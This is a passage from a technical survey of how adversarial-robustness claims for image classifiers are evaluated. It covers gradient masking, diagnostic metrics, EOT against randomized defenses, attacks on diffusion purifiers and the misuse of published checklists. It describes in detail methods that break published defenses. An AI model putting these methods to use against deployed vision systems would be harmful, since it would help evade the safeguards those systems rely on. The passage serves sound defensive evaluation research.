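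This test can raise false alarms. Near a loss of 2.3, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so the predicted rise in loss has to be much larger than that. An attack that uses BPDA also fails the test because it uses the gradient of a substitute layer. In that case, a clearly positive ratio is enough.

### How a large logit gap corrupts the gradient

Take a model with two classes. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the right class, $z_r$ that of its rival, and $m = z_y - z_r$ the gap. The softmax gives the rival the probability $p_r = 1/(1 + e^m)$, and the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Its gradient with respect to the input is

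$$\nabla_x L = p_r \nabla_x z_r + (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y = p_r\,(\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y),$$

because $p_y - 1 = -p_r$. In exact arithmetic, a larger gap only shortens this vector and leaves the signs that PGD follows unchanged.

In 32-bit arithmetic, however, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so a standard implementation rounds $1 + e^{-m}$ to exactly 1 once the gap $m$ exceeds about 17. The loss and $p_y - 1$ are then both exactly 0. The much smaller number $p_r$ stays nonzero because the format represents numbers near zero more finely.

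| Gap $m$ | Exact $p_r$ | Computed loss | Computed slope for $z_y$ | Computed slope for $z_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | $-6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 10 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 110 | $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

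At a gap of 110, the whole gradient vanishes and PGD stays where it is. At a gap of 20, the gradient isn't zero, but one of its two terms is missing. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises $z_y$ at a rate of 3 and $z_r$ at a rate of 1. The attacker should darken the pixel, because brightening it widens the gap. But the computed gradient contains only the rival's term, which is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel. An evaluator who only counts zero gradients would miss this error. The error does less harm when one logit rises about as much as the other falls, as on the ballot classifiers, because the remaining term then usually has the right sign.

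The margin loss $z_r - z_y$ has the gradient $\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y$ whatever the gap between the two logits, so it avoids both problems. It helps only if the softmax causes the saturation. If an earlier step flattens the logits, as in the network that rounds them, the margin loss is flat too.

### Weak attacks on ordinary networks

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) identified three superficial causes of attack failure in networks not designed as defenses: a loss near zero, layers that are not differentiable everywhere, and a need for more iterations.

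The near-zero loss appeared in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization. On images where FGSM succeeded at a budget of 8/255, the logit gap averaged 7.20 and the gradient length averaged 2.07. Where FGSM failed, the gap averaged 18.73 and the gradient length 0.034. The best remedy was to replace the true label in the loss with the second most likely class and move toward that class. With a gap of 20, this loss has slopes of 1 and −1 for the two logits, so it gives the same direction as the margin loss. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax also helped, though usually less.

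ReLU and max-pooling layers both create kinks in the loss surface. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, while max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window. A perturbation can switch which inputs get through, which the gradient at the starting point doesn't account for. An FGSM step at 8/255 switched 7.73 percent of the ReLU units and 20.60 percent of the pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan used BPDA with smooth substitutes for both layers. This usually changed the results of iterative attacks by about a point or less, but it lowered accuracy under FGSM by ten points on one network.

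The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255 before and after the remedies for near-zero loss and kinks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | FGSM | FGSM with remedies | PGD | PGD with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 19.50 | 8.74 | 2.55 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-10, small network with batch normalization | 28.66 | 6.89 | 6.26 | 0.07 |
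| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 21.90 | 5.94 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28 | 49.74 | 34.30 | 4.06 | 3.69 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 11.32 | 7.44 | 7.94 | 4.22 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 19.78 | 2.88 | 2.02 | 0.36 |

The PGD comparison is fair because ordinary PGD had as many random starts as the improved version had attempts. FGSM has no random start, so part of its improvement may come from the extra attempts.

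The need for more iterations appeared in a WideResNet trained with increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. After five PGD iterations at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, this network had 7.11 percent accuracy, compared with 0.12 percent for a network without the penalty. After 100 iterations, its accuracy was below 0.1 percent. To save iterations, Lee and Chandrakasan started PGD in a direction $u$ in which the gradient changes quickly. For a random unit vector $d$, a small distance $\delta$ and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, they computed

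$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + \delta d) - \nabla L(x)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{Hd}{\|Hd\|_2}.$$

This takes two extra gradients. With the same total of five gradients, it lowered accuracy from 7.11 to 4.82 percent, and a related method lowered accuracy to 3.60 percent.

These are small changes for PGD on networks with almost no robustness, but they can overturn a conclusion about what makes networks robust. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 points more robust under ordinary PGD. The remedies for near-zero loss and kinks reduced the difference to 0.41 points. An adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD fell by less than a point when the attack improved, as we would expect if its robustness is real.

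The remedies don't find every adversarial example. For one MNIST network, exact verification showed that 52.40 percent of test images were robust. Accuracy was 54.96 percent under ordinary PGD and 54.09 percent under the improved attack, so the improved attack still missed adversarial examples for 1.69 percent of the images.

### Metrics for gradient masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* turns several of these observations into scores. All five are averages over test images.

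- Gradient norm: the length of the loss gradient, $\|\nabla_x L\|_2$.
- FGSM–PGD cosine similarity: $\cos(\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, \delta_{\text{PGD}})$, where the $\delta$ are the perturbations that the two attacks return. PGD runs for ten steps of a quarter of the budget.
- PGD collinearity: the average of $\cos(\delta^{(i)}, \delta^{(i+1)})$ over successive PGD steps.
- Linearization error: $|\hat{l}(x') - l(x')| / |l(x')|$, where $l$ is the logit of the predicted class and $\hat{l}$ its straight-line extrapolation from $x$ to a perturbed image $x'$.
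- Robustness information: $\cos(f(x'), f(x))$, where $f$ is the gradient of the difference between the new and old class's logits, and $x'$ is a nearby adversarial example found with DeepFool.

The study applied them to 25 CIFAR-10 networks. Three were undefended. Eleven used simple defenses, such as adversarial training with one-step or iterative attacks, and eleven came from published papers. It identified six of the 22 defended networks as masked, using signs such as a large difference between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack. Its test results give these ranges:

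| Metric | 16 defended, not masked | 6 defended, masked | 3 undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM–PGD cosine similarity, 8/255 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.07–0.48 | 0.06–0.29 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.43–0.68 | 0.06–0.31 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Linearization error, 8/255 | 0.09–1.11 | 2.01–11.28 | 3.85–5.35 |
| Gradient norm | 0.008–0.052 | 0.021–0.742 | 0.068–0.254 |
| Robustness information | 0.51–0.91 | 0.14–0.79 | 0.34–0.78 |

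The first three metrics completely separate the masked defenses from the unmasked ones, while the ranges of the other two overlap. The most useful result is for two published defenses, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. Their accuracy at 8/255 was 73.5 and 67.5 percent under PGD and only half a point lower under the black-box SPSA attack, but AutoAttack reduced both to 39.0 percent. Comparing PGD with SPSA would have raised little suspicion, but the defenses' cosine similarities of 0.45 and 0.48 were well below those of the sound defenses.

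The undefended networks also score badly on these three metrics, even though PGD easily reduces their accuracy to zero. Bad scores therefore indicate a strongly curved loss surface, which does not necessarily stop an iterative attack. A low cosine similarity is suspicious mainly when the network also appears robust under PGD. Durgule's measurements of successive gradients support this caution.

The evidence for clean separation is also limited. The study included only six masked networks and developed its metrics on four of them. It labeled networks as masked partly because FGSM did much worse than stronger attacks, which is close to what the cosine similarity measures. The scores depend on the architecture, so the evaluator needs a trusted robust network of the same type for comparison. These checks don't help when the gradient is zero, because the cosine similarity is then undefined.

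Automated tools have begun to include such diagnostics. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a screening step that includes the stationarity gap was right about masking in 92 percent of the configurations it flagged. This figure does not measure how many masked models the step missed.

### Drawing a slice of the loss surface

A plot can show where the loss rises around an image. The evaluator picks a unit vector $d_1$, often pointing toward a known adversarial example or along the gradient, and a random vector $v$. Removing the part of $v$ that lies along $d_1$ gives a perpendicular direction:

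$$d_2 = \frac{v - (v \cdot d_1)\,d_1}{\|v - (v \cdot d_1)\,d_1\|_2}.$$

The evaluator then computes $L(x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2)$ on a grid of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and plots the result as a surface. A grid of 41 by 41 points takes 1,681 forward passes.

A simpler plot shows the loss along the gradient direction only. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, the loss of an undefended network rises quickly along this line and stays high. On a defended network without masking it rises only a little, while on masked networks it jumps near the image and then falls, forming a peak that FGSM overshoots.

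A plot of the loss surface can miss adversarial examples, depending on the directions plotted. Lee and Chandrakasan plotted the loss around an image whose cross-entropy was zero. The loss stayed flat along the model's own gradient, even at 16/255, but rose easily along a gradient computed on another model. A plot using only the model's own gradient and a random direction would have made the model look robust. Random directions generally reveal little, for the same reason that random noise is a weak attack. With 3,072 pixel values, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/55 of the slope along the gradient.

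The grid can also be too coarse to show small steps in the loss. The network that rounds its logits very finely would produce a smooth-looking plot, although its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the loss has saturated, the plot may be flat while the logits change a lot, so it helps to plot the margin too. A slice covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions around one image. A jagged or flat slice is a good reason to investigate, but a smooth one is weak evidence that the attack works.

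### Randomized defenses: fix, attack, restore

Carlini and colleagues' advice to fix a model's random choices, mentioned in the previous section, leads to the following procedure.

1. The evaluator fixes one set of random choices and uses it both for computing gradients and for checking predictions.
2. The evaluator attacks this deterministic model. If it is an ordinary network without adversarial training, a working attack should reduce its accuracy to nearly zero. If the attack fails, averaging gradients over random draws will not repair it.
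3. Once the attack works, the evaluator restores the randomness and averages the gradients of $k$ independent draws at each step, which is EOT.
4. The evaluator tests the final images with fresh random draws.

The repeated gradients from the start of the inspection help in choosing $k$. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine similarity between gradients from two independent draws. If each gradient is the true average plus independent noise, the mean of $k$ gradients has a cosine similarity with the true average of roughly

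$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, this is 0.32 for one draw, 0.73 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred.

Stochastic activation pruning, an ICLR 2018 defense that randomly switches off neurons, shows why step 2 matters. Athalye and colleagues summed ten gradient samples at each step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9 percent at a budget of 0.015 and to 0 percent at 0.031. They also had to fix a numerical fault that averaging alone would not have solved, because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10 percent even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, so the result did not depend on lucky random draws.

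Success with fixed randomness does not show that the real defense is broken, because an attack must also work on random draws it has not used. The team whose defense resized images at random had attacked a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting images were overfitted to those patterns, so they often failed on new ones.

### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense

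A November 2024 re-evaluation used several of these methods together to test a defense that makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and classifies the stack of copies. The defense also reads class scores from several layers of the network and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and returns the third-highest remaining value for each class.

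The defense looked credible because its paper reported 72 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, in an evaluation that included AutoAttack. Large perturbations aimed at a class such as "cat" also produced images with catlike features, as they often do for robust networks, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of gradient masking. The first was a plot of the loss surface between an image and an adversarial example. With the defense's randomness on, the surface was full of tall spikes. With the randomness fixed, it was much smoother but still had a marked local minimum. Averaging the loss over many random draws gave a stable overall shape with small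 spikes. The second was the binarization test, which plants adversarial examples in a modified copy of a defense. The original attack passed this test in only 60 percent of cases.

The team then built a stronger attack, mainly by replacing CrossMax with a simple average while searching for adversarial examples. They tested the resulting images on the full defense. The table shows accuracy in percent at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. A plus sign means the attack keeps the preceding changes.

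| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + transfer from the model without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more steps, more EOT draws and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| APGD with transfer and EOT | 16.4 | 16.8 |
| + larger budget at the start of the search | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| + 1,000 steps in total | 13.8 | 15.9 |
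| Best of the PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The last row counts an image as broken if either attack broke it. APGD started with a larger budget, but this shrank to 8/255 before the search ended, so the final images stayed within the limit.

The loss plots suggested that randomness was the main obstacle, but removing CrossMax lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, while adding EOT lowered it by only 5. These drops don't cleanly separate the two effects, because the 500 PGD steps had probably already averaged out some of the noise. Still, the plot with fixed randomness had a local minimum, which suggested another problem. CrossMax is a plausible cause because its output for each class depends on only a few of the layer scores, and a small step can change which ones.

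The models were trained with the official code because the defense's larger, adversarially trained models were not public. With 100 images and standard deviations of up to four points, the small differences between the strongest attacks mean little, but the drop from AutoAttack is far too large to be noise. Zhang and colleagues concluded that interpretable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness.

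The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug of its own. It ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, which allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's creators, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program that contains only the original defense and data. This program can also confirm that every perturbation is within the budget.

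### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. A purification defense adds noise to the input, removes it with such a model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The aim is to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and reported that its accuracy under Square Attack directly showed "insensitivity to gradient masking". But DiffPure is randomized, and randomness also weakens Square Attack, so this result doesn't rule out gradient masking.

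Computing exact gradients through dozens of denoising steps takes too much memory for standard software, so evaluators used approximations. *ADBM* (2024) found the adaptive evaluations of DiffPure insufficient for this reason. BPDA with the identity function as a substitute for the purifier works poorly here because, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains, diffusion purifiers substantially alter even a clean image.

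Checkpointing gives exact gradients in principle. The software stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest when backpropagation needs it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined:

- Rounding caused some programs to recompute steps at slightly different times from those in the forward pass.
- Some did not reproduce the original random noise, which matters for purifiers whose guidance depends on it.
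- Some ignored the paths by which the original image guides the denoising.
- Many attacks averaged too few gradients.

They released corrected software and verified its gradients against ordinary backpropagation. An evaluator can run the same check on a purification shortened to fit in memory.

Testing with a single purification per image also inflated the results. If an altered image fools the model in 20 percent of purifications, a single trial usually counts it as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. Averaged over many images, single trials correctly estimate accuracy against an attacker who gets one attempt, though they don't measure the risk from repeated attempts. Kassis and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the single trial statistically invalid.

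The following CIFAR-10 results, in percent at 8/255, partly separate the two problems. GDMP is a purifier that uses the original image as guidance.

| An image counts as broken if the model errs on | Purifier | Earlier result | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| one purification of the final image | DiffPure | 62.11 | 48.05 |
| | GDMP | 24.53 | 19.53 |
| any of 20 purifications of the final image | DiffPure | 56.25 | 30.86 |
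| | GDMP | 40.97 | 10.55 |
| any of 10 purifications at any attack step | DiffPure | 36.91 | 17.19 |
| | GDMP | 31.05 | 7.03 |

The earlier results come from different studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In the last two rows, the attack also changed from PGD to AutoAttack. With 256 test images, the 5-point drop for GDMP under a single purification could be due to chance, but most of the other drops are too large to be.

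The earlier figures in the last two rows come from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Wang, Fu and colleagues had already criticized single trials, and they also argued that EOT itself misdirects the attack because it averages gradients from vulnerable and robust purifications. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented it with corrected gradients and compared it with ordinary EOT, this time using a majority vote over ten purifications. On DiffPure, accuracy was 38.28 percent under the selective attack and 39.45 percent under ordinary EOT, a difference of three images. On GDMP, the selective attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 25.39 percent compared with 16.8 percent under ordinary EOT. This suggests that faulty gradients were the larger problem.

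BPDA is also weak under the majority vote. It left DiffPure with 72.27 percent accuracy, 33 points more than the attack with exact gradients did.

Part of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attacked purifiers with their randomness fixed and concluded that the purifiers mainly evade effective attack directions and do little to remove the perturbation.

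The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Standard software omits the second-order derivatives that this guidance needs, so the original evaluation had no meaningful gradients. Kassis and colleagues reduced the reported robust accuracy from 92.67 percent to 25.78 percent under a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73 percent when a single error counted as a successful attack. Counting zero gradients, or checking whether the loss changed as the gradients predicted, might have exposed the missing gradient path before any attack was run.

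Kassis and colleagues also developed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighboring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity. It reduced majority-vote accuracy to at most 3.13 percent on every purifier and classifier they tested. These perturbations are not kept within the 8/255 limit, so the result shows a different weakness and does not correct the figures above. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0 percent accuracy for two standard purifiers under this attack and much better results for its own purifier, which also withstood examples transferred from a standard one. As with Kang and Baek's detector, failed transfer is weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

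## Published checklists and how defense papers use them

Most of the checks described so far come from two lists, published in 2018 and 2019, that were meant to catch weak attacks. Many defense papers have since used these checks instead as proof that an attack was strong enough and that the defense is therefore robust.

### The five warning behaviors

Athalye and colleagues published the first list in their 2018 survey. They described five "characteristic behaviors" of defenses that mask gradients:

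1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative attacks.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100 percent success.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists five behaviors that suggest a defense masks its gradients. It warns that these "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients", so a defense could mask its gradients and show none of the five.

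Athalye and colleagues once counted the absence of warning signs in a defense's favor. They believed that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not obfuscate gradients, and noted that its original evaluation had tested for all five behaviors. They had also attacked the defense themselves without contradicting its claimed accuracy, which is stronger evidence.

Carlini (2018) turned the list into practical advice in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. His first requirement, ahead of all the checks, was to design an attack against the specific defense. He compared a defense tested only against existing attacks to a cipher that shifts each letter by 14 places because everyone knows how to undo a shift of 13. The new cipher defeats the old attack but is no more secure. An evaluation that does everything else on his list but doesn't include an attack designed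 for the defense is, in his words, "fundamentally flawed". He later marked the page as out of date and referred readers to the longer 2019 checklist.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues sorted their items roughly into three groups, according to how much damage a mistake does and how many evaluations it concerns.

| Group | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | A mistake can invalidate the whole robustness claim | No precise threat model; no adaptive attack; no released code or model; failed sanity tests on success rates |
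| Common pitfalls | A mistake can hide a useless defense, but the item does not apply to every kind of defense | No gradient-free or transfer attack; no averaging over randomness; no test of convergence |
| Special-case pitfalls | The item exposes flaws in a few evaluations and gives extra evidence in others | No random-noise attack; no targeted attack; no test of a new attack on models known to be weak |

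A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Released code is in the first group of checklist items because a written description rarely specifies a defense completely. In a re-evaluation of the ICLR 2018 defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

All five warning behaviors reappear in the severe group, although random noise is only one of several comparison attacks there. The detailed advice on noise is in the special-case group, where the minimum is 10,000 samples per image, far fewer than the paper's explanatory text recommends. The doubling test for iterations is in the middle group, so an evaluator who read only the severe items would miss the advice to check that the attack had converged.

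Carlini and colleagues recommend some checks that go well beyond the five behaviors, such as running both targeted and untargeted attacks. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct class, while targeted ones raise the score of another, and either approach can succeed where the other fails. They also suggest removing the components meant to provide robustness and attacking what remains. If that model still looks robust, some other component is probably disrupting the attack.

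"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A completely ineffective defense could probably satisfy all of them. Some of the strongest defenses, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy every item. This is consistent with the 2018 remark about the same defense, since the 2019 list is much longer than the original five behaviors.

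Both limits come from how the list was compiled. Carlini and colleagues included an item only if it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of. The list therefore records past mistakes, and they expected future mistakes to be different. The first item under severe flaws is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

### From warning signs to certificates

By 2022, researchers were using the five behaviors as a test for their defenses to pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel et al., 2022) cites eight papers that did this, most of them about defenses that add random noise to a network. The typical argument was that the defense showed none of the five behaviors, so its robustness did not come from obfuscated gradients.

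Papers vary widely in how much testing supports this argument, and some rely on a single check. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* relies on accuracy falling to about zero at a larger budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* relies on Square Attack being the weakest attack in AutoAttack.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) ran many more checks in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. Their defense, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), extends adversarial training to perturbations large enough that some altered images begin to look like another class. A section titled "Gradient Masking Checks" covers one-step, iterative and black-box attacks and a range of perturbation budgets. It also reports that the loss under FGSM rises linearly with the budget,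 which suggests that the gradient predicts the loss well near the image.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) is a more recent example. CLIP is a network that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder with adversarial training and used it to judge how similar two images are. They tested it on NIGHTS, an existing dataset of human similarity judgments. Each test item has a reference image and two candidates, and the model must pick the candidate that people find more similar to the reference. The attacker alters the reference image.

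The table compares the reported checks. GAMA is a gradient attack that runs for 100 steps here, and all percentages are accuracies under attack.

| Check | OA-AT, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Robust CLIP on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| One-step against iterative attack | 65.0% against 51.4% (GAMA) at 8/255 | Not among the checks in this part of the appendix |
| Black-box against white-box attack | 31.2% (Square Attack) against 22.7% (GAMA) at 16/255 | Square Attack with 5,000 queries broke no image that APGD had missed |
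| Larger budgets | 51.4%, 36.0% and 22.7% at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 (GAMA) | Accuracy falls as the budget grows |
| Very large budget | 0% with seven steps of PGD | 0% |
| More iterations | No continued decline with 1,000 steps of PGD | 74.3% with 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 iterations at 4/255 |
| More restarts | Accuracy levels off within 1,000 restarts, above the AutoAttack figure | Not among the checks in this part of the appendix |

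Addepalli and colleagues concluded that their results confirm the absence of gradient masking, "verifying that the model is truly robust". The results are good evidence only for a weaker conclusion. One of the black-box comparisons provides almost no evidence, because the black-box version of FGSM lowered accuracy only from 80.2 to 78.5 percent at 8/255. Almost any gradient attack would be stronger than that, even with masked gradients. The linear loss is an average over 1,000 images, so it would still rise in a straight line if the gradient were zero on a minority of them and their loss stayed constant.

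AutoAttack gives stronger support. It counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, and it left 50.9 percent accuracy at 8/255, half a point less than GAMA did. If Square Attack had broken many images that gradient attacks could not, this gap would probably be larger. The account of these checks includes no test with plain random noise, but this omission matters little because Square Attack is a much better random search.

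A pass also applies only to the network that was tested. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) train on heavily altered copies of the images and gradually raise the perturbation budget. For comparison, they also trained networks with the budget fixed at 8/255. On a ResNet-18, the two schedules gave nearly the same accuracy under GAMA, 51.2 and 51.4 percent. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, accuracy was 31.0 percent with the fixed budget and 57.0 percent with the rising one. During the fixed-budget run, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack dropped suddenly after epoch 87 while clean accuracy rose, which Addepalli and colleagues attributed to gradient masking. Testing only the ResNet-18 would not have revealed this problem. The budget and loss curves for OA-AT also come from a ResNet-18, although the OA-AT paper does report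 results for the WideResNet under AutoAttack combined with further targeted attacks.

Croce and colleagues made the better black-box comparison because they checked image by image whether Square Attack found anything that APGD had missed. Their iteration test is also clear, since accuracy under an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 fell only from 66.1 to 65.6 percent when the attack ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 100.

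The design of the model rules out some of the failures described earlier. Its two scores are cosine similarities, so each lies between −1 and 1 and the gap between them is at most 2. The probability of the wrong answer is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \approx 0.12,$$

and the cross-entropy cannot saturate as it did on the ballot classifiers. With only two classes, the cross-entropy also rises whenever the margin shifts toward the wrong answer, so maximizing one maximizes the other. Zero accuracy at a very large budget is also the correct result here, because the attacker can submit the wrong candidate itself as the reference image.

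The main gap is that Croce and colleagues did not run all the checks on the same model. They varied the budget on a version fine-tuned with image labels, and ran the iteration test and Square Attack on a version fine-tuned without them. This is a small weakness because the two versions are closely related, but the fixed-budget WideResNet shows that related networks can behave differently.

Stronger attacks later weakened several defenses whose papers had cited a passed check. Tramèr and colleagues broke the ensemble whose falling accuracy curve had been cited as evidence against gradient masking. DiffPure's accuracy under Square Attack had also been cited as evidence against masking, and Kassis and colleagues substantially lowered its robust accuracy by correcting the gradients. Popovic and colleagues studied a third case, a defense that had reportedly passed all five checks.

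### The Parametric Noise Injection counterexample

Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), a defense that Rakin, He and Fan published in 2019, adds random noise inside a network every time it runs. For a value $v_i$ in a layer, which may be a weight or an output, the network uses

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values in that layer. The network learns the noise strength $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. It can learn one strength for a whole layer, one for each channel, or one for each value.

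Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without this noise. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on all 1,000 classes. They attacked each network using PGD with ten steps and five restarts, then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step for the ResNet and 5 for the transformer. The ranges below cover the different ways of adding noise, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

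| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4 | 66.6–70.3 | 59.0–62.7 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9 | 55.1–63.4 | 42.6–48.0 |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3 | 44.5–44.8 | 40.6–41.1 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2 | 30.0–31.1 | 25.9–26.1 |

Under ordinary PGD, every noisy network appeared more robust than the same architecture without noise, by up to 12.5 points. Under EOT, which averages the attack's gradients, they all did worse than the noise-free network. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell from 60.4 percent under ordinary PGD to 42.6 percent under EOT. At least most of the apparent benefit came from making the gradients noisy.

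The further claim that PNI makes networks less robust has weaker support. All the figures are upper bounds from a ten-step attack, and a longer attack might lower the noise-free results too. Under FGSM with EOT, the noisy transformers did slightly better than the noise-free ones, for example 41.6 percent compared with 40.0 percent at a budget of 4/255.

PNI probably passed the five checks because moderate noise weakens a gradient attack without making it useless. Suppose gradients from two random draws have an average cosine similarity of 0.3. The formula in the previous section then gives a cosine similarity with the true average of about 0.55 for one gradient and about 0.96 for the mean of 25. An attack that follows single gradients still makes progress, so it can beat FGSM and random noise, succeed more often with a larger budget, and eventually break every image. It can also beat query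 attacks, which randomness often weakens even more. The attack can therefore pass all five checks while missing many adversarial examples.

The counterexample is also incomplete. Popovic and colleagues cite the PNI paper for the claim that the defense passes all five checks, but give no results for the individual checks. Their own table covers only the first check, showing that PGD beat FGSM on every noisy network. They also trained new networks with a method published after PNI, so the original checks and the EOT attack concern different networks. They have shown that a reported pass does not rule out masking. Showing the same for a carefully measured pass would require running all five checks and the EOT attack on the same network.

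The result shows that gradients can be masked even when none of the five behaviors appears, but it does not affect the inference that an attack is probably weak if one does. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 defenses are sound and 100 mask their gradients, and that 95 of the sound ones and 60 of the masked ones pass the checks. Then 60 of the 155 defenses that pass are masked, or 39 percent, compared with 40 of the 45 that fail, or 89 percent. Nobody has measured the real pass rates, and a published pass may be weaker evidence than in this example because a team can keep adjusting its tests until they look right.

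Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with EOT to the test, but acknowledge that this still wouldn't cover every case. The 2019 checklist already includes averaging over randomness for randomized defenses, so their result counts against using the five behaviors alone. The 2018 paper that lists those behaviors also covers EOT, the technique that exposed PNI.

### Why broken evaluations continued

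The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 appeared after the 2018 list, yet their original evaluations still overstated their robustness. The researchers who proposed the defenses may have neglected the list's checks, or the checks may have been unable to reveal the flaws.

Neglect clearly explains some failures. The papers on the broken ensemble, AI-Guardian, and SABRE all contained results that violate the rules for larger budgets, the last two as late as 2023 and 2024. Readers could find these problems in the published results without running a new experiment.

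Other failures would have passed the checks. Tramèr and colleagues listed an unsuitable loss function as a problem in five of the thirteen cases. If FGSM, PGD and a score-based black-box attack all maximize the same unsuitable loss, they may miss the same adversarial examples while their success rates stay in the expected order. The 2019 checklist includes choosing a loss that causes misclassification, but evaluators have to understand the defense to know whether they have done so. Nearly all of the thirteen papers had tried adaptive attacks, so the failures were not simply a result of ignoring the advice.

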